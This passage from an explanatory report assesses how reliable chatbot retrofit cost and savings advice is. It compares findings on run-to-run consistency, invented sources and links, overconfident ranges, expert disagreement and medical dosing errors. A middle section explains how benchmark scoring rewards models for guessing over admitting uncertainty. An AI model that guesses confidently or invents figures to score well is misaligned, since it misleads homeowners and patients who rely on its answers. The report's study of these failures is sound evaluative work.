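| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single run and averaged 85.8% on the stricter test of answering correctly on all 16 runs. If errors were random, a model with 97% accuracy would pass the stricter test only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The real scores are higher because a model's errors cluster on particular questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the other half from questions that it got right on only some runs. Asking again can expose only the errors that vary between runs.

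These scores probably understate how consistent current models are on text. The researchers chose questions that earlier models had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. On text alone, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the stricter test. But the questions have definite answers and need no outside information, so advice that rests on a guessed heat load and price will probably vary more. Nobody appears to have run a similar test on retrofit questions.

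Consistency also depends on how long the model reasons. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5% on the stricter test for mathematical and step-by-step text questions with a high reasoning setting, but 55.1% with a low one. Small models also still make simple mistakes. Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases where a model made a mistake in carrying out a simple text procedure, 111 of them from the smallest models. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the correct result and then wrote down a different one. Someone using a small model or a low reasoning setting can't assume that the arithmetic is right.

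Consistent answers can be wrong too. If five runs all give a heat pump payback of 8 to 10 years, they may all have used the same national price for a job that costs twice as much locally. A homeowner learns more by asking for the chatbot's assumptions and replacing the ones they can check. The yearly heating bill is especially useful because it replaces two guesses, the heat load and the energy price. A measure that saves a third of the heat saves about a third of that bill, whatever the fuel.

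## How often are figures and sources invented, and do chatbots say when they are unsure?

A homeowner who asks where a chatbot got its heat pump price will often get a link. The link may be dead, or it may open a real page that doesn't contain the price, so checking that the link works isn't enough. A figure can also go wrong in two other ways.

| Failure | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
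| The source doesn't exist | A link to a government heat pump guide that nobody wrote | Open the link, or find the document itself |
| The source exists but doesn't contain the figure | A real guide that gives no prices | Look for the number in the document |
| The figure has no source | "Insulation usually saves 30%" | Ask for the source or calculation, then compare with a bill or a quote |
| The figure is real but belongs to a different case | Savings from gas-heated houses, quoted for a house with electric heaters | Compare the place, year, units and conditions |

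Invented titles are harder to catch than invented links, because a program can check whether a link opens. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early study of ChatGPT's models in which the false references often combined real authors' names with made-up titles. Finding a work in a search doesn't prove that it exists. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found references in Google Scholar that match no real publication, and their share has risen steeply since 2024. A reference may also be to a real paper even if its DOI (a permanent identifier) is dead. According to *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), when LLMs cite real papers, they get the title right most often and the DOI least often.

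Someone has to read the source a chatbot cites to find out whether it contains the figure the chatbot gives. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) gives the example of a model that puts the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 at 6% when the World Bank's figure is 5.7%. It also cites a test in which researchers gave an LLM an altered drug dose and the model sometimes "corrected" it to another value. The paper proposes using software to check each number in an answer against the source data.

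A chatbot asked for a missing source may invent one, so an independent figure, such as an installer's quote, is a better check.

The hardest error to catch is a real figure applied to the wrong case, because the link works and the number is on the page. *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from life cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. Published estimates for bioenergy range from −56 to 163 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule, depending on what the analyst counts and what they assume about the soil. A chatbot could quote either number accurately and still be badly wrong about a particular fuel.

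### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by OpenAI researchers, attributes invented facts partly to pre-training and partly to the tests that developers use afterwards.

Some facts follow a pattern, while others, such as birthdays, have to be memorised one at a time. The researchers show that a model fresh from pre-training should have an error rate on these arbitrary facts at least equal to the share of them that appears exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should invent at least 20% of birthdays, even if the data contain no errors. Installation prices are probably a mixed case. A model can learn that bigger jobs cost more, but much of the price difference between two installers in the same town follows no pattern.

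Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests give no credit for that answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks the team examined, nine gave none and the other gave at most partial credit.

Suppose a test awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing then has a higher expected score than abstaining, even for a stranger's birthday, where the chance of being right is about 1 in 365. Suppose a model reliably answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and a fifth of its guesses at the other 40 are right. It scores 68 if it guesses and 60 if it abstains, but guessing adds 32 false statements. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the model would score only 36 by guessing.

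Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t) = (p − t) ÷ (1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t.

| Chance that the answer is right | No penalty | t = 0.5, penalty 1 | t = 0.75, penalty 3 | t = 0.9, penalty 9 |
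|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it shows only that tests reward guessing, not how much of the guessing in today's chatbots comes from those tests. A talk about the paper, also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, makes the stronger claim that post-training could in principle reduce hallucinations to zero. Such a model would decline many questions, which users may not want.

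The theory also assumes that the training data are correct. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version had no notion of truth. In that version, a "fact" was anything that could appear in the training documents, so an electricity price from 2020 would count as a fact.

The scheme's biggest weakness for technical advice is that it classes every answer as right, wrong or "I don't know". An estimate of $5,000 for a $5,130 heat pump is useful, while $15,000 is not, yet both are wrong if the test requires the exact price. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme ignores the size of an error and doesn't account for context the user hasn't given, such as the type of heating. Giving a model web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better than "I don't know" whenever the search finds nothing useful.

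### How often chatbots get facts and sources wrong

Donaldson and colleagues ran one of the few expert tests in an environmental field. They gave 22 short tasks in life cycle assessment to 11 general-purpose models from early 2025, without web search. Seventeen practitioners, who didn't know which model had written which answer, submitted 168 reviews and judged that 37% of the responses contained inaccurate or misleading information. The rate was 25% for the best models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 62.5% for DeepSeek R1. However, the survey displayed DeepSeek's chain of thought as part of its answer, which confused reviewers.

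The 37% counts every answer with at least one mistake, even if the rest was good, so it is not the share of statements that were false. Most answers had only one reviewer, so the researchers couldn't measure how often experts agreed. The paper's discussion gives the share of answers with factual errors as around one in five, but doesn't explain why this differs from the 37%.

In the tasks that asked for citations, reviewers marked up to 40% of some models' citations as invented but none from the Claude, Mistral, Nova and OpenAI models. The researchers conclude that the true rate for those four is probably below about 10%, but it could be higher. If a model invents 10% of its citations, a sample of ten will contain no invented ones 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Ruling out a 10% rate with 95% confidence would take 29 citations with none invented.

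Web search makes chatbots less reliant on memory for sources, but they still invent some links. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested 53,090 links from ten models' and agents' answers to 100 research questions on finance, science and technology. They counted a link as invented if it didn't open and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores old web pages, had no copy of it.

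| | Links per answer | Didn't open | Apparently never existed | Invented links per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 6 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 16 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o search preview | 4 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.3 |
| OpenAI deep research | 41 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 113 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 15 |

The deep research agents search in several steps and write long reports. On these figures, about 15 of the 113 links in a typical Gemini report would lead to pages that never existed, even though the number of links makes the report look thoroughly sourced. The researchers call their rates for invented links lower bounds, but the true rates could be lower, because a real page that disappeared before the archive copied it would also count as invented.

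In a second test, three models with web search answered questions from 32 fields. The share of links that didn't open was 8.5% for GPT-5.1, 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures include links to real pages that had gone offline. Claude's share was higher in medicine, at 17.4%. Architecture was among the fields with the fewest dead links.

This problem is largely fixable. When Rao and colleagues gave the models a tool for checking links, the share of confirmed dead links fell below 1% for all three. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged. The tool also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visits. Even when a link works, the page may not support the figure, and the researchers didn't test whether it did.

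Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests general factual knowledge across more than 40 topics and deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. At its launch in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. By spring 2026, the highest accuracy that Artificial Analysis reported was 57%, for GPT-5.5, and the lowest hallucination rate was 17%, for Grok 4.20. The hallucination rate is the share of questions that a model answers wrongly, rather than declining to answer, among those it doesn't get right.

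Developers' own tests show the same trade-off. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, gave wrong answers to only 12.1% of the questions in a multilingual test, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the model's system card (the developer's report on its tests of the model). But it answered "unsure" to 55.2%, which leaves at most a third correct. Anthropic reports that on questions answered from memory, the later Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, with a slightly lower net score.

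Newer models seem to make fewer false claims overall. Anthropic describes hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. In OpenAI's tests on prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations, 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, according to Aigazine. However, 5.8% of GPT-5.2's responses contained at least one major error. An error rate per claim is much lower than a rate per response because one response contains many claims. If an answer makes ten independent claims and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the answer has nearly a 10% chance of containing an error.

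Claimer's *Public evidence library* also cites OpenAI as saying that GPT-5.5 Instant makes 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes medical, legal and financial prompts. This relative reduction could mean a fall from 10% to about 5% or from 1% to about 0.5%, and someone asking about a dose needs to know which.

These rates depend heavily on the model, and they show that a chatbot with web search can still invent a source. They come from different tasks and measure different things, from dead links to responses with any error, and none of them applies to retrofit prices.

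### Are the ranges wide enough?

A chatbot that doesn't know an exact price can give a range instead of declining to answer. If it says it is 90% sure that a heat pump will cost between $4,500 and $6,000, the true cost may still fall outside that range, but across many such ranges, about nine in ten should contain the true value. A model whose 90% ranges contain the true value only six times in ten is overconfident.

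Very wide ranges would pass this test without helping anyone, so researchers also use an interval score that penalises width:

score = width + (2 ÷ α) × distance by which the range misses the true value

where α is the share of misses allowed, or 0.1 for a 90% interval. Lower scores are better. If the heat pump turns out to cost $6,000, a range of $5,000 to $5,500 scores 500 + 20 × 500 = 10,500. A range of $4,000 to $7,000 scores 3,000. This does for estimates what a penalty for wrong answers does for factual questions, since it makes false confidence costly. It also takes the size of the error into account.

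In *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025), small models estimated, to the nearest power of ten, quantities such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. GPT-4o-mini's 90% intervals contained the reference answer 63% of the time. Asking for 99% intervals raised this only to 64%. The researchers suggest that each run of a model covers only part of the range of possibilities and misses the extremes. If that's right, asking several times and combining the intervals should help.

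*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested eleven models on forecasts of 1,000 quantities, such as the world's silver shortage in 2025, and let them search a collection of news articles first. All were overconfident. Their 90% ranges contained the true value between 61.5% of the time and 79.1%, the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Larger models did better, and the models did worst on very large numbers. They also did worse when the prompt asked for a range without specifying a confidence level. The share of ranges containing the true value then fell from 75.3% to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6% to 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. A homeowner is therefore better off asking for a 90% range than a "likely" one.

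*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) reports the worst results. The researchers asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, for population statistics such as rates of illness, personality scores and salaries. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. More reasoning didn't consistently help. In a small follow-up with web search, Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error more than doubled, while GPT-5.2's errors roughly halved, though possibly by chance.

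The wording of the prompts may explain part of this poor result. At least one prompt asked for a "95% confidence interval", which in a survey usually describes the error from interviewing a sample instead of everyone. If a model included only that error and left out its own uncertainty about the survey's result, its range would be much too narrow.

Calibration also appears to be improving. Qin and Andriushchenko found that newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally did better than their predecessors. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested how sure models were of their answers, rather than the ranges they gave. It sorted answers by stated confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap was 16.9 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4, 11.0 for Sonnet 4.5 and 9.6 for Sonnet 4.6. The larger Opus models improved less steadily, with gaps of 12.4 points for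 Opus 4.1, 14.1 for Opus 4.5 and 6.9 for Opus 4.6. The one human tester had a gap of 5.3 points.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports less encouraging results on questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. GPT-5.2 was right in only 33.7% of the 104 cases where it was at least 90% confident. Claude Opus 4.5 was right in 70%, but it had only 20 such cases. These figures may be unreliable, because the paper's text gives error rates of 15% to 32% at that level of confidence, while its table implies 66% for GPT-5.2.

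A company that offers a chatbot for cost estimates can correct the chatbot's overconfidence if it has enough past jobs with known prices. The method, called conformal prediction, measures how far the true prices fell from the chatbot's estimates and widens new ranges to match. Suppose the chatbot estimates $5,500 for a heat pump, with a range of $5,000 to $6,000. If 90% of past prices fell within 2.5 range widths of the estimate, the corrected range is $3,000 to $8,000. Epstein and colleagues and Hobor and colleagues each found that, after this correction, most intervals contained the true value about as often as intended. The method works only if new jobs resemble the old ones, and it doesn't make the estimate itself more accurate.

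### What an exact figure implies

A price of $4,237 sounds better researched than "about $4,000", but the extra digits may come from arithmetic alone. A chatbot could guess that air sealing and insulation cost $28.25 per m² and multiply that by the invented house's 150 m² to get $4,237.50. If it had guessed $26, the answer would have been $3,900. Even a typical error of only 10% would be about $420, so the last two digits would be meaningless.

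Chatbots can also give exact figures because tests reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues compare two answers to a question about a date, "September 30" and "sometime in autumn." If a test accepts only the exact date, the vaguer answer earns no credit, even when the model has no basis for a more precise one.

Some exact figures reflect knowledge. The invented house's heat pump price of $5,130 comes from a price list and a known size, and an installer's quote for $4,237 is an amount the owner can expect to pay. A chatbot can invent "about $4,000" as easily as $4,237, so rounding isn't a reliable sign of honesty, but it does imply less precision. In the Philippine example, growth was 5.7%, so "about 6%" would have been fair and "6.0%" would have been wrong.

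The width of a chatbot's range is a better clue to the accuracy of its estimate than the number of digits. In Qin and Andriushchenko's test, all the models tended to give wider ranges when their estimates were further from the truth, although the ranges were too narrow on average. If a chatbot estimates $4,237 but gives a 90% range of $2,500 to $7,000 when asked, the owner would do better to budget with the range and get a quote.

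## How good are the experts and simulations used as the standard?

An installer's quote is a better guide to a price than a chatbot's estimate, but installers, energy auditors and simulations are all sometimes wrong. In the retrofit tests described so far, a chatbot's answer counts as wrong whenever it disagrees with a simulation or an auditor. If the reference answer is wrong, the chatbot can lose marks for good advice.

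The tests may also hold chatbots to an unfairly high standard, because most households never see a simulation of their home or meet a good auditor. Shu and colleagues point out that homeowners rely on friends' experiences, subsidy rules and contractors instead. Assessors can also be hard to find. For the Department of Energy and Climate Change's *Green Deal Assessment Mystery Shopping Research* (2014), researchers asked British households to book four energy assessments each. Booking took numerous calls, and some households dropped out because they couldn't find four assessors. A chatbot that is worse than a good auditor might still give better advice than households would otherwise get.

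### Predicted and measured savings

The strongest evidence on predicted savings comes from a randomised trial. *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* (Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram, 2018) studied about 30,000 low-income households in Michigan that probably qualified for free retrofits from a federal programme. The programme pays only for measures that an audit tool predicts will save more than they cost.

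The researchers couldn't force anyone to get a retrofit, so they used almost 7,000 home visits and more than 32,000 phone calls to encourage a random quarter of the households to apply. This raised the share that got a retrofit from about 1% to about 6%. The effect of a retrofit is the difference in energy use between the encouraged households and the rest, divided by those five percentage points. For example, a 1% difference would mean each extra retrofit cut a household's energy use by 20%.

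| Average per household | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Energy saved per year | 16,400 kWh | 5,000 kWh |
| Money saved per year | $653 | $232 |
| Payback period for work costing $4,585 | 7 years | 20 years |

The retrofits cut energy use by about 20%, less than a third of the predicted saving. The measures were expected to last 16 years on average, so at the measured rate of saving they would wear out before they recovered their cost.

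Households don't seem to have cancelled out the savings by turning up the heating. Surveyors found no clear difference in indoor temperature, and the retrofitted homes had their thermostats set slightly lower. Fowlie and colleagues think the audit tool is the most likely cause of the gap between predicted and actual savings. It overestimated the homes' gas use before the work by more than 25%. That explains only part of the gap, because the predicted savings were more than three times too high. The tool must also have greatly overestimated the share of energy that the work would save.

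*Decomposing the Wedge Between Projected and Realized Returns in Energy Efficiency Programs* (Christensen, Francisco and colleagues, 2021) examines why more than 9,800 homes in Illinois achieved only about 51% of their predicted energy savings. Errors in the engineering model explained up to 41% of the shortfall, mainly because the model overestimated the savings from wall insulation. Differences in workmanship explained up to 43%, and extra heating by the households up to 6%. These are upper limits because the causes can overlap.

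More recent studies also find modest savings. The *GHG SMETER Project Executive Summary* (2025) used smart-meter data to estimate heat loss in English homes that had received government grants. Insulation reduced heat loss by about 20 watts, from about 250, for each degree of difference between indoor and outdoor temperatures. A model based on the homes' energy certificates predicted a reduction of about 60 watts, although the researchers warn that poor data probably inflated that figure.

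*Impact of Residential Retrofits on Gas and Electricity Consumption in France* (Andral, Leduc and colleagues, 2026) reports that insulation cut heating energy by 7% to 27% in homes with electric heating and by 7% to 19% in homes with gas. The data came from a company that sells retrofits and would have little reason to understate the savings. In the invented house from earlier, air sealing and attic insulation save a third of the heat, which looks optimistic by comparison.

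A simulation can be fairly accurate about energy use and still badly wrong about savings. *EPC Accuracy Research Project* (Few, Godoy Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) found that British energy certificates overestimate energy use in gas-heated homes by an average of 16%. They overestimate it in older homes but underestimate it in new ones. If the same pattern holds when an old home is improved, the predicted energy use will be too high before the work and too low afterwards. Suppose a model predicts a fall from 20,000 to 10,000 kWh a year, and the real fall is from 16,000 to 11,000. Neither figure is wrong by more than 25%, but the predicted saving is twice the real one.

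The chatbot tests used EnergyPlus, which is more detailed than these audit tools and certificates, so its errors may be smaller. But some causes of error remain. Shu and colleagues simulated each retrofit by giving the house the new product's specifications, which assumes that the installer does the job properly.

Simulations are probably a better standard for ranking measures than for estimating their savings. A commentary in the journal Buildings and Cities reports that most users trust simulations to show the scale of differences between design options, while most modellers agree that they don't predict actual performance. The English smart-meter results partly support this, because all the insulation measures saved less than the model predicted but their relative savings were broadly as expected. However, external wall insulation fell furthest short, with about a third of the predicted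 reduction, and wall insulation was also the main problem in Illinois. A reference answer from a simulation may therefore rank wall insulation too high.

### Modellers and auditors disagree

People who run simulations don't always know which inputs matter. In *The building performance gap*, Imam, Coley and Walker (2017) asked 108 building modellers to judge how important 21 inputs, such as insulation values and occupancy schedules, were to a real home's energy use. The researchers then changed one input at a time in a simulation based on measurements from that home. The modellers' judgements correlated little with the results or with each other. A quarter of the modellers appeared to do worse than someone answering at random, and neither experience nor higher qualifications helped.

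Some modellers objected when newspapers blamed them for buildings that use more energy than predicted. In *Model answer*, Diamond and das Bhaumik argue that everyone in design and construction shares the responsibility. Their point about blame is fair, but it doesn't explain the test results. A more relevant limitation is that the modellers answered from judgement alone, whereas at work they can change an input and see what happens. The study is therefore better evidence about unaided judgement than about simulations. The chatbots in the 400-home test also had no simulation to run, so these modellers may be a fairer comparison for them than EnergyPlus is.

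Assessors who visit the same house can also reach different conclusions. In the British mystery-shopping study, 29 homes had usable results from four assessors, plus a fifth who worked for the researchers. No home got the same list of measures from all five. In two homes, the number of recommended measures ranged from one to seven.

In another home, one assessor discussed the options with the occupant and recommended only loft insulation. The second and third assessors recommended three and four measures, but not loft insulation. The fourth recommended eight. If the first assessor's list were the reference answer, the second and third would each have an F1 of zero.

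Some of this variation is legitimate, since some assessors recommended only what they thought suited the household and others listed everything that might be worth considering. But the assessors also recorded different facts about the same home. They never all agreed on how long a home's heating was on, and for one home they put it at 6, 5, 3 and 1.5 hours a day. One assessor recorded more than ten showers a day for a household of three.

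These differences also affected estimates of heating costs. *Investigating the consistency and quality of EPC ratings and assessments* (Jenkins, Simpson and Peacock, 2017) reports that the highest and lowest estimates for the same home differed by an average of £355 a year, at a time when the average British household's gas bill was £493. The sample was small. Assessors also typically had only a week's training, so more experienced auditors may agree more often.

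Disagreement on this scale would limit the score any adviser could get in Curcio's New York benchmark, which treats auditors' recommendations as correct. If two auditors each recommend four measures for a building and have two in common, one auditor's F1 against the other is 0.5, about what the open-weight LLM with retrieval scored. Nobody appears to have measured how much New York's auditors agree, so it's unclear how much better the LLM could have done, though a conventional model's higher score shows that some improvement was possible.

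### One price for every house

A payback period also depends on the cost of the work, which varies widely. In *Every Retrofit is a Snowflake*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 17,456 retrofit measures from 1,948 buildings. Within a single category, the middle half of costs commonly spanned a factor of 10 to 100. The median cost of a lighting retrofit was about $1,000 in places of worship and $31,500 in unrefrigerated warehouses.

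These costs are for whole jobs, so much of the spread must come from differences in building size. Most of the buildings were also commercial, and the figures come from audits and owners' records. The cost of the same work on houses probably varies less, but the data show that one figure can't represent a type of retrofit. They also show that choosing the cheapest measure, as many chatbots did, is a poor way to find the shortest payback. Of the nine categories the researchers compared, measures to reduce the electricity used by plug-in equipment had the lowest median cost, about $1,000, but the longest median payback, about 17 years, compared with 2.2 years for lighting.

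Human advisers can be just as vague about prices. In *The problem with Energy Performance Certificates*, the British consumer organisation Which? describes certificates that put the price of solid wall insulation at £4,000 to £14,000 for both a two-bedroom terraced house and a four-bedroom detached one.

The reference answers in the 400-home test left out local subsidies as well as local prices. If the owner of the invented house could get a $2,000 grant for sealing and insulation, the cost would fall from $4,500 to $2,500 and the payback period from 15 years to 8.3, slightly shorter than the heat pump's 8.6. A chatbot that accounted for the grant and recommended insulation would be marked wrong, even though its answer was right for the owner.

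Shu and colleagues' later dataset has a different limitation. For each of the nine types of retrofit, they simulated only one option, at the upper end of performance. The reference answer therefore couldn't include a more modest heating system or window, even if it would pay back sooner.

### Advice from people who sell the work

For many households, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is a contractor. Shu and colleagues warn that contractors may recommend their standard products instead of what suits the house best, particularly on small jobs with low profit margins. Fowlie and colleagues also note that retrofit contracts don't penalize contractors for missing the promised savings.

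There is less direct evidence of biased advice than these incentives might suggest. The British mystery shoppers reported little inappropriate selling, although they dealt with authorised assessors, few of whom made their fee depend on later work. The Illinois study found large differences in workmanship, but poor work is a separate problem from biased advice.

A chatbot doesn't install boilers, so it doesn't gain a sale by recommending one. But its training data may include plenty of marketing by companies that install them, and some of the sources ChatGPT cited in the Oslo experiment were company websites.

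### Which chatbot errors are still errors?

A chatbot that disagrees with a simulation about savings may be closer to the truth. If the chatbot assumed that sealing and insulation would save 15% of the heat in the invented house, and a simulation predicted a third, the owner would have good reason to take the lower figure seriously because of the field studies. A test based on simulated savings would count the chatbot's figure as a large error.

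But random mistakes in the reference answers can't explain a score close to chance. Suppose the reference names the best of ten categories for only half of the homes, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the other nine. An adviser who is right for 80% of homes would then score 41%. The six models averaged 11% on payback in the 400-home test, which would mean they were right for only 12% of homes. Even if the reference were right for just 30% of homes, the models would be right for about 15%.

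This calculation assumes that the reference's mistakes are unrelated to the chatbots' choices, which may not be true of the faulty electricity bills described earlier.

But some of the chatbots' faults are visible without a reference answer. Picking the lowest price doesn't answer a question about the shortest payback, and recommending one package for all 400 homes ignores large differences in climate, heating fuel and insulation. When a chatbot gives conflicting recommendations for the same house and goal, they can't all be the best. The same is true when human assessors contradict one another, but a homeowner who hears from only one won't notice.

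The shortage of good experts also doesn't show that a chatbot is better than the alternatives. To find out, researchers would have to ask chatbots, ordinary contractors and homeowners with a search engine about the same houses, then compare the advice with metered savings and real quotes. Nobody appears to have done this for retrofits. A chatbot may help a household that would otherwise follow a salesman's advice, but harm one that would otherwise wait and keep its $5,000.

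## Does the same pattern appear in medicine and personal finance?

The pattern in the retrofit findings mostly holds in medicine. Chatbots calculate doses well when the question supplies the numbers, but much less reliably when they have to work out which numbers apply. Personal finance fits the pattern less closely. In one large simulation, people who followed chatbots' rough advice on saving and investing would generally have ended up with more money.

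### Doses with all the numbers supplied

A nurse giving a child 300 mg of ibuprofen from a syrup with 100 mg in every 5 ml needs 300 ÷ 100 × 5 = 15 ml. Levin, Orkaby and colleagues (2025) gave nine questions of this kind to 101 nurses from children's and newborn wards and to three LLMs between June and August 2024 (*Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?*). In another question, a 10 kg child was to receive 10 mg per kg of the painkiller dipyrone from a bottle with 1.25 g in 5 ml. The child needs 100 mg and each ml contains 250 mg, so the answer is 0.4 ml.

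ChatGPT-4o and Claude got all nine right, while the nurses averaged 93.1%. Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, got six right (67%). The paper gives Claude's version as 3.0 in some places and 3.5 in others.

Nine questions are too few to show that the two better chatbots beat the nurses. Someone with a 93.1% chance of answering each question correctly, the nurses' average, would get a perfect score about half the time (0.931⁹ ≈ 0.53). The questions also didn't test whether the chatbots would notice a prescription with the wrong dose per kg, which correct arithmetic alone would not reveal.

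### A written protocol to follow

Tacrolimus stops the body from rejecting a transplanted kidney, but too much is toxic, so doctors measure its level in the blood and adjust the dose. In *Protocol-constrained AI enhances tacrolimus dosing accuracy in kidney transplant care*, Bizer, Garcia Valencia and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 the Mayo Clinic's written rules for adjusting the dose, along with each simulated patient's latest blood level, current daily dose and target range. They then reviewed the answers, changed the instructions so that the model had to check each step in a fixed order, and ran the same cases again.

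| Share of 288 cases | First instructions | Refined instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the protocol | 72.9% | 91.7% |
| Gravest errors, which could harm a patient | 13.9% | 1.0% |
| Changed the dose in the wrong direction | 5.6% | 0% |
| Error in calculating the final dose | 20.8% | 14.9% |
| Incorrect final dose | 26.0% | 8.0% |
| Rounding error | 2.4% | 11.1% |

The refined instructions nearly eliminated the most serious errors. How much the final doses improved depends on whether one uses the count for "calculation error" or the count for "incorrect dose", and the paper doesn't explain how the two differ. Some rounding errors were unavoidable. For example, raising a dose of 3 mg by 20% to 30% gives 3.6 to 3.9 mg, but the doses came in steps of 0.5 mg, so neither 3.5 nor 4 mg is in the range. The researchers counted ten cases with that range as errors, although no available dose would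 have been right.

The model had every number it needed, yet it departed from the protocol in more than a quarter of cases on the first attempt. Unlike the nurses' questions, this task has several rules that interact. The model has to compare the blood level with the target, find the matching percentage, check whether the level is so high that the patient should skip a dose instead, and then calculate. In two of the three grave errors that remained, the model failed to tell the patient to skip a dose. In the third, it more than doubled a dose.

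The score with the refined instructions may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers tested them on the same cases they had used to write them. The LLM still sometimes gave different answers when a case was repeated, and reproducibility rose only from 77.3% to 86.7%. Rules this explicit can be applied without an LLM, and the researchers mention that their earlier rule-based system for dialysis patients followed its protocol almost perfectly.

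### Choosing the formula

A medical calculator turns facts about a patient into a number, such as a risk score. A doctor first has to choose a calculator that suits the patient and the question. *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support* (Wan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested nine LLMs on that choice, using 1,009 multiple-choice questions about 35 calculators.

On a subset of 100 questions, the best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 66.0% and two human annotators averaged 79.5%. The confidence intervals overlap slightly (56.7% to 75.3% for o1 and 73.5% to 85.0% for the humans), so the true gap could be small.

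Of the best models' mistakes, 49.3% were comprehension errors and only 7.1% came from not knowing enough about the calculators. In the retrofit test, many models likewise treated the payback question as a question about the lowest price.

### Choosing the dose

Kidneys remove many antibiotics from the blood. When the kidneys fail, these drugs stay in the body longer, unless a machine that continuously filters the blood is also removing them. For a patient on such a machine, the right dose depends on how fast the body and the machine together clear the drug, and there is little published evidence to guide dosing.

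In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) gave three such cases to the free versions of six chatbots between July and September 2025. The patients were a 25-year-old woman whose kidneys had stopped producing urine, and an 11-year-old and a two-year-old, both on blood-filtering machines. The prompts gave each patient's weight, the target drug concentration and, for the two children, the machine settings. The chatbots had to work out how quickly the drug would leave the body, which is the equivalent of the heat load in a retrofit calculation.

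Six investigators each asked all six chatbots about every case. Each investigator also asked one chatbot about the cases three times, to see how much its answers varied.

| | Agreement with the literature | Agreement with LexiComp, a drug reference | Average variation in daily dose between repeats | Answers that admitted uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 94.3% | 72.3% | 50% | 50% |
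| Claude | 69.3% | 27.7% | 108% | 100% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 69.3% | 69.3% | 126% | 6% |
| Perplexity | 69.3% | 63.7% | 263% | 33% |
| ChatGPT | 50% | 41.7% | 469% | 0% |
| Gemini | 27.9% | 5.7% | 248% | 33% |

The variation is the gap between the highest and lowest dose as a percentage of the lowest. ChatGPT's 469% means its highest dose for the same patient was, on average, 5.7 times its lowest. The largest variation in the study was 1,000%, an elevenfold difference. ChatGPT's doses varied the most, and its answers never expressed uncertainty.

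The same answers were much more reliable on what a doctor should consider than on the dose. Of the 108 main answers, 98% recommended measuring the drug's level in the blood, and 88% mentioned toxicity. The retrofit pattern appeared here within single replies, which usually listed sound precautions but often gave an unsound dose.

ChatGPT's doses weren't reliable, even though it used equations for how the body handles a drug in 15 of its 18 answers and the researchers judged all of those equations appropriate. OpenEvidence, a product trained on medical literature and marketed to clinicians, used no equations but always cited real and relevant sources, and it agreed with the literature most often. That fits the New York audit benchmark, where retrieval helped more than reasoning. But OpenEvidence isn't a general-purpose chatbot, so its score is weak evidence of what an ordinary user can expect.

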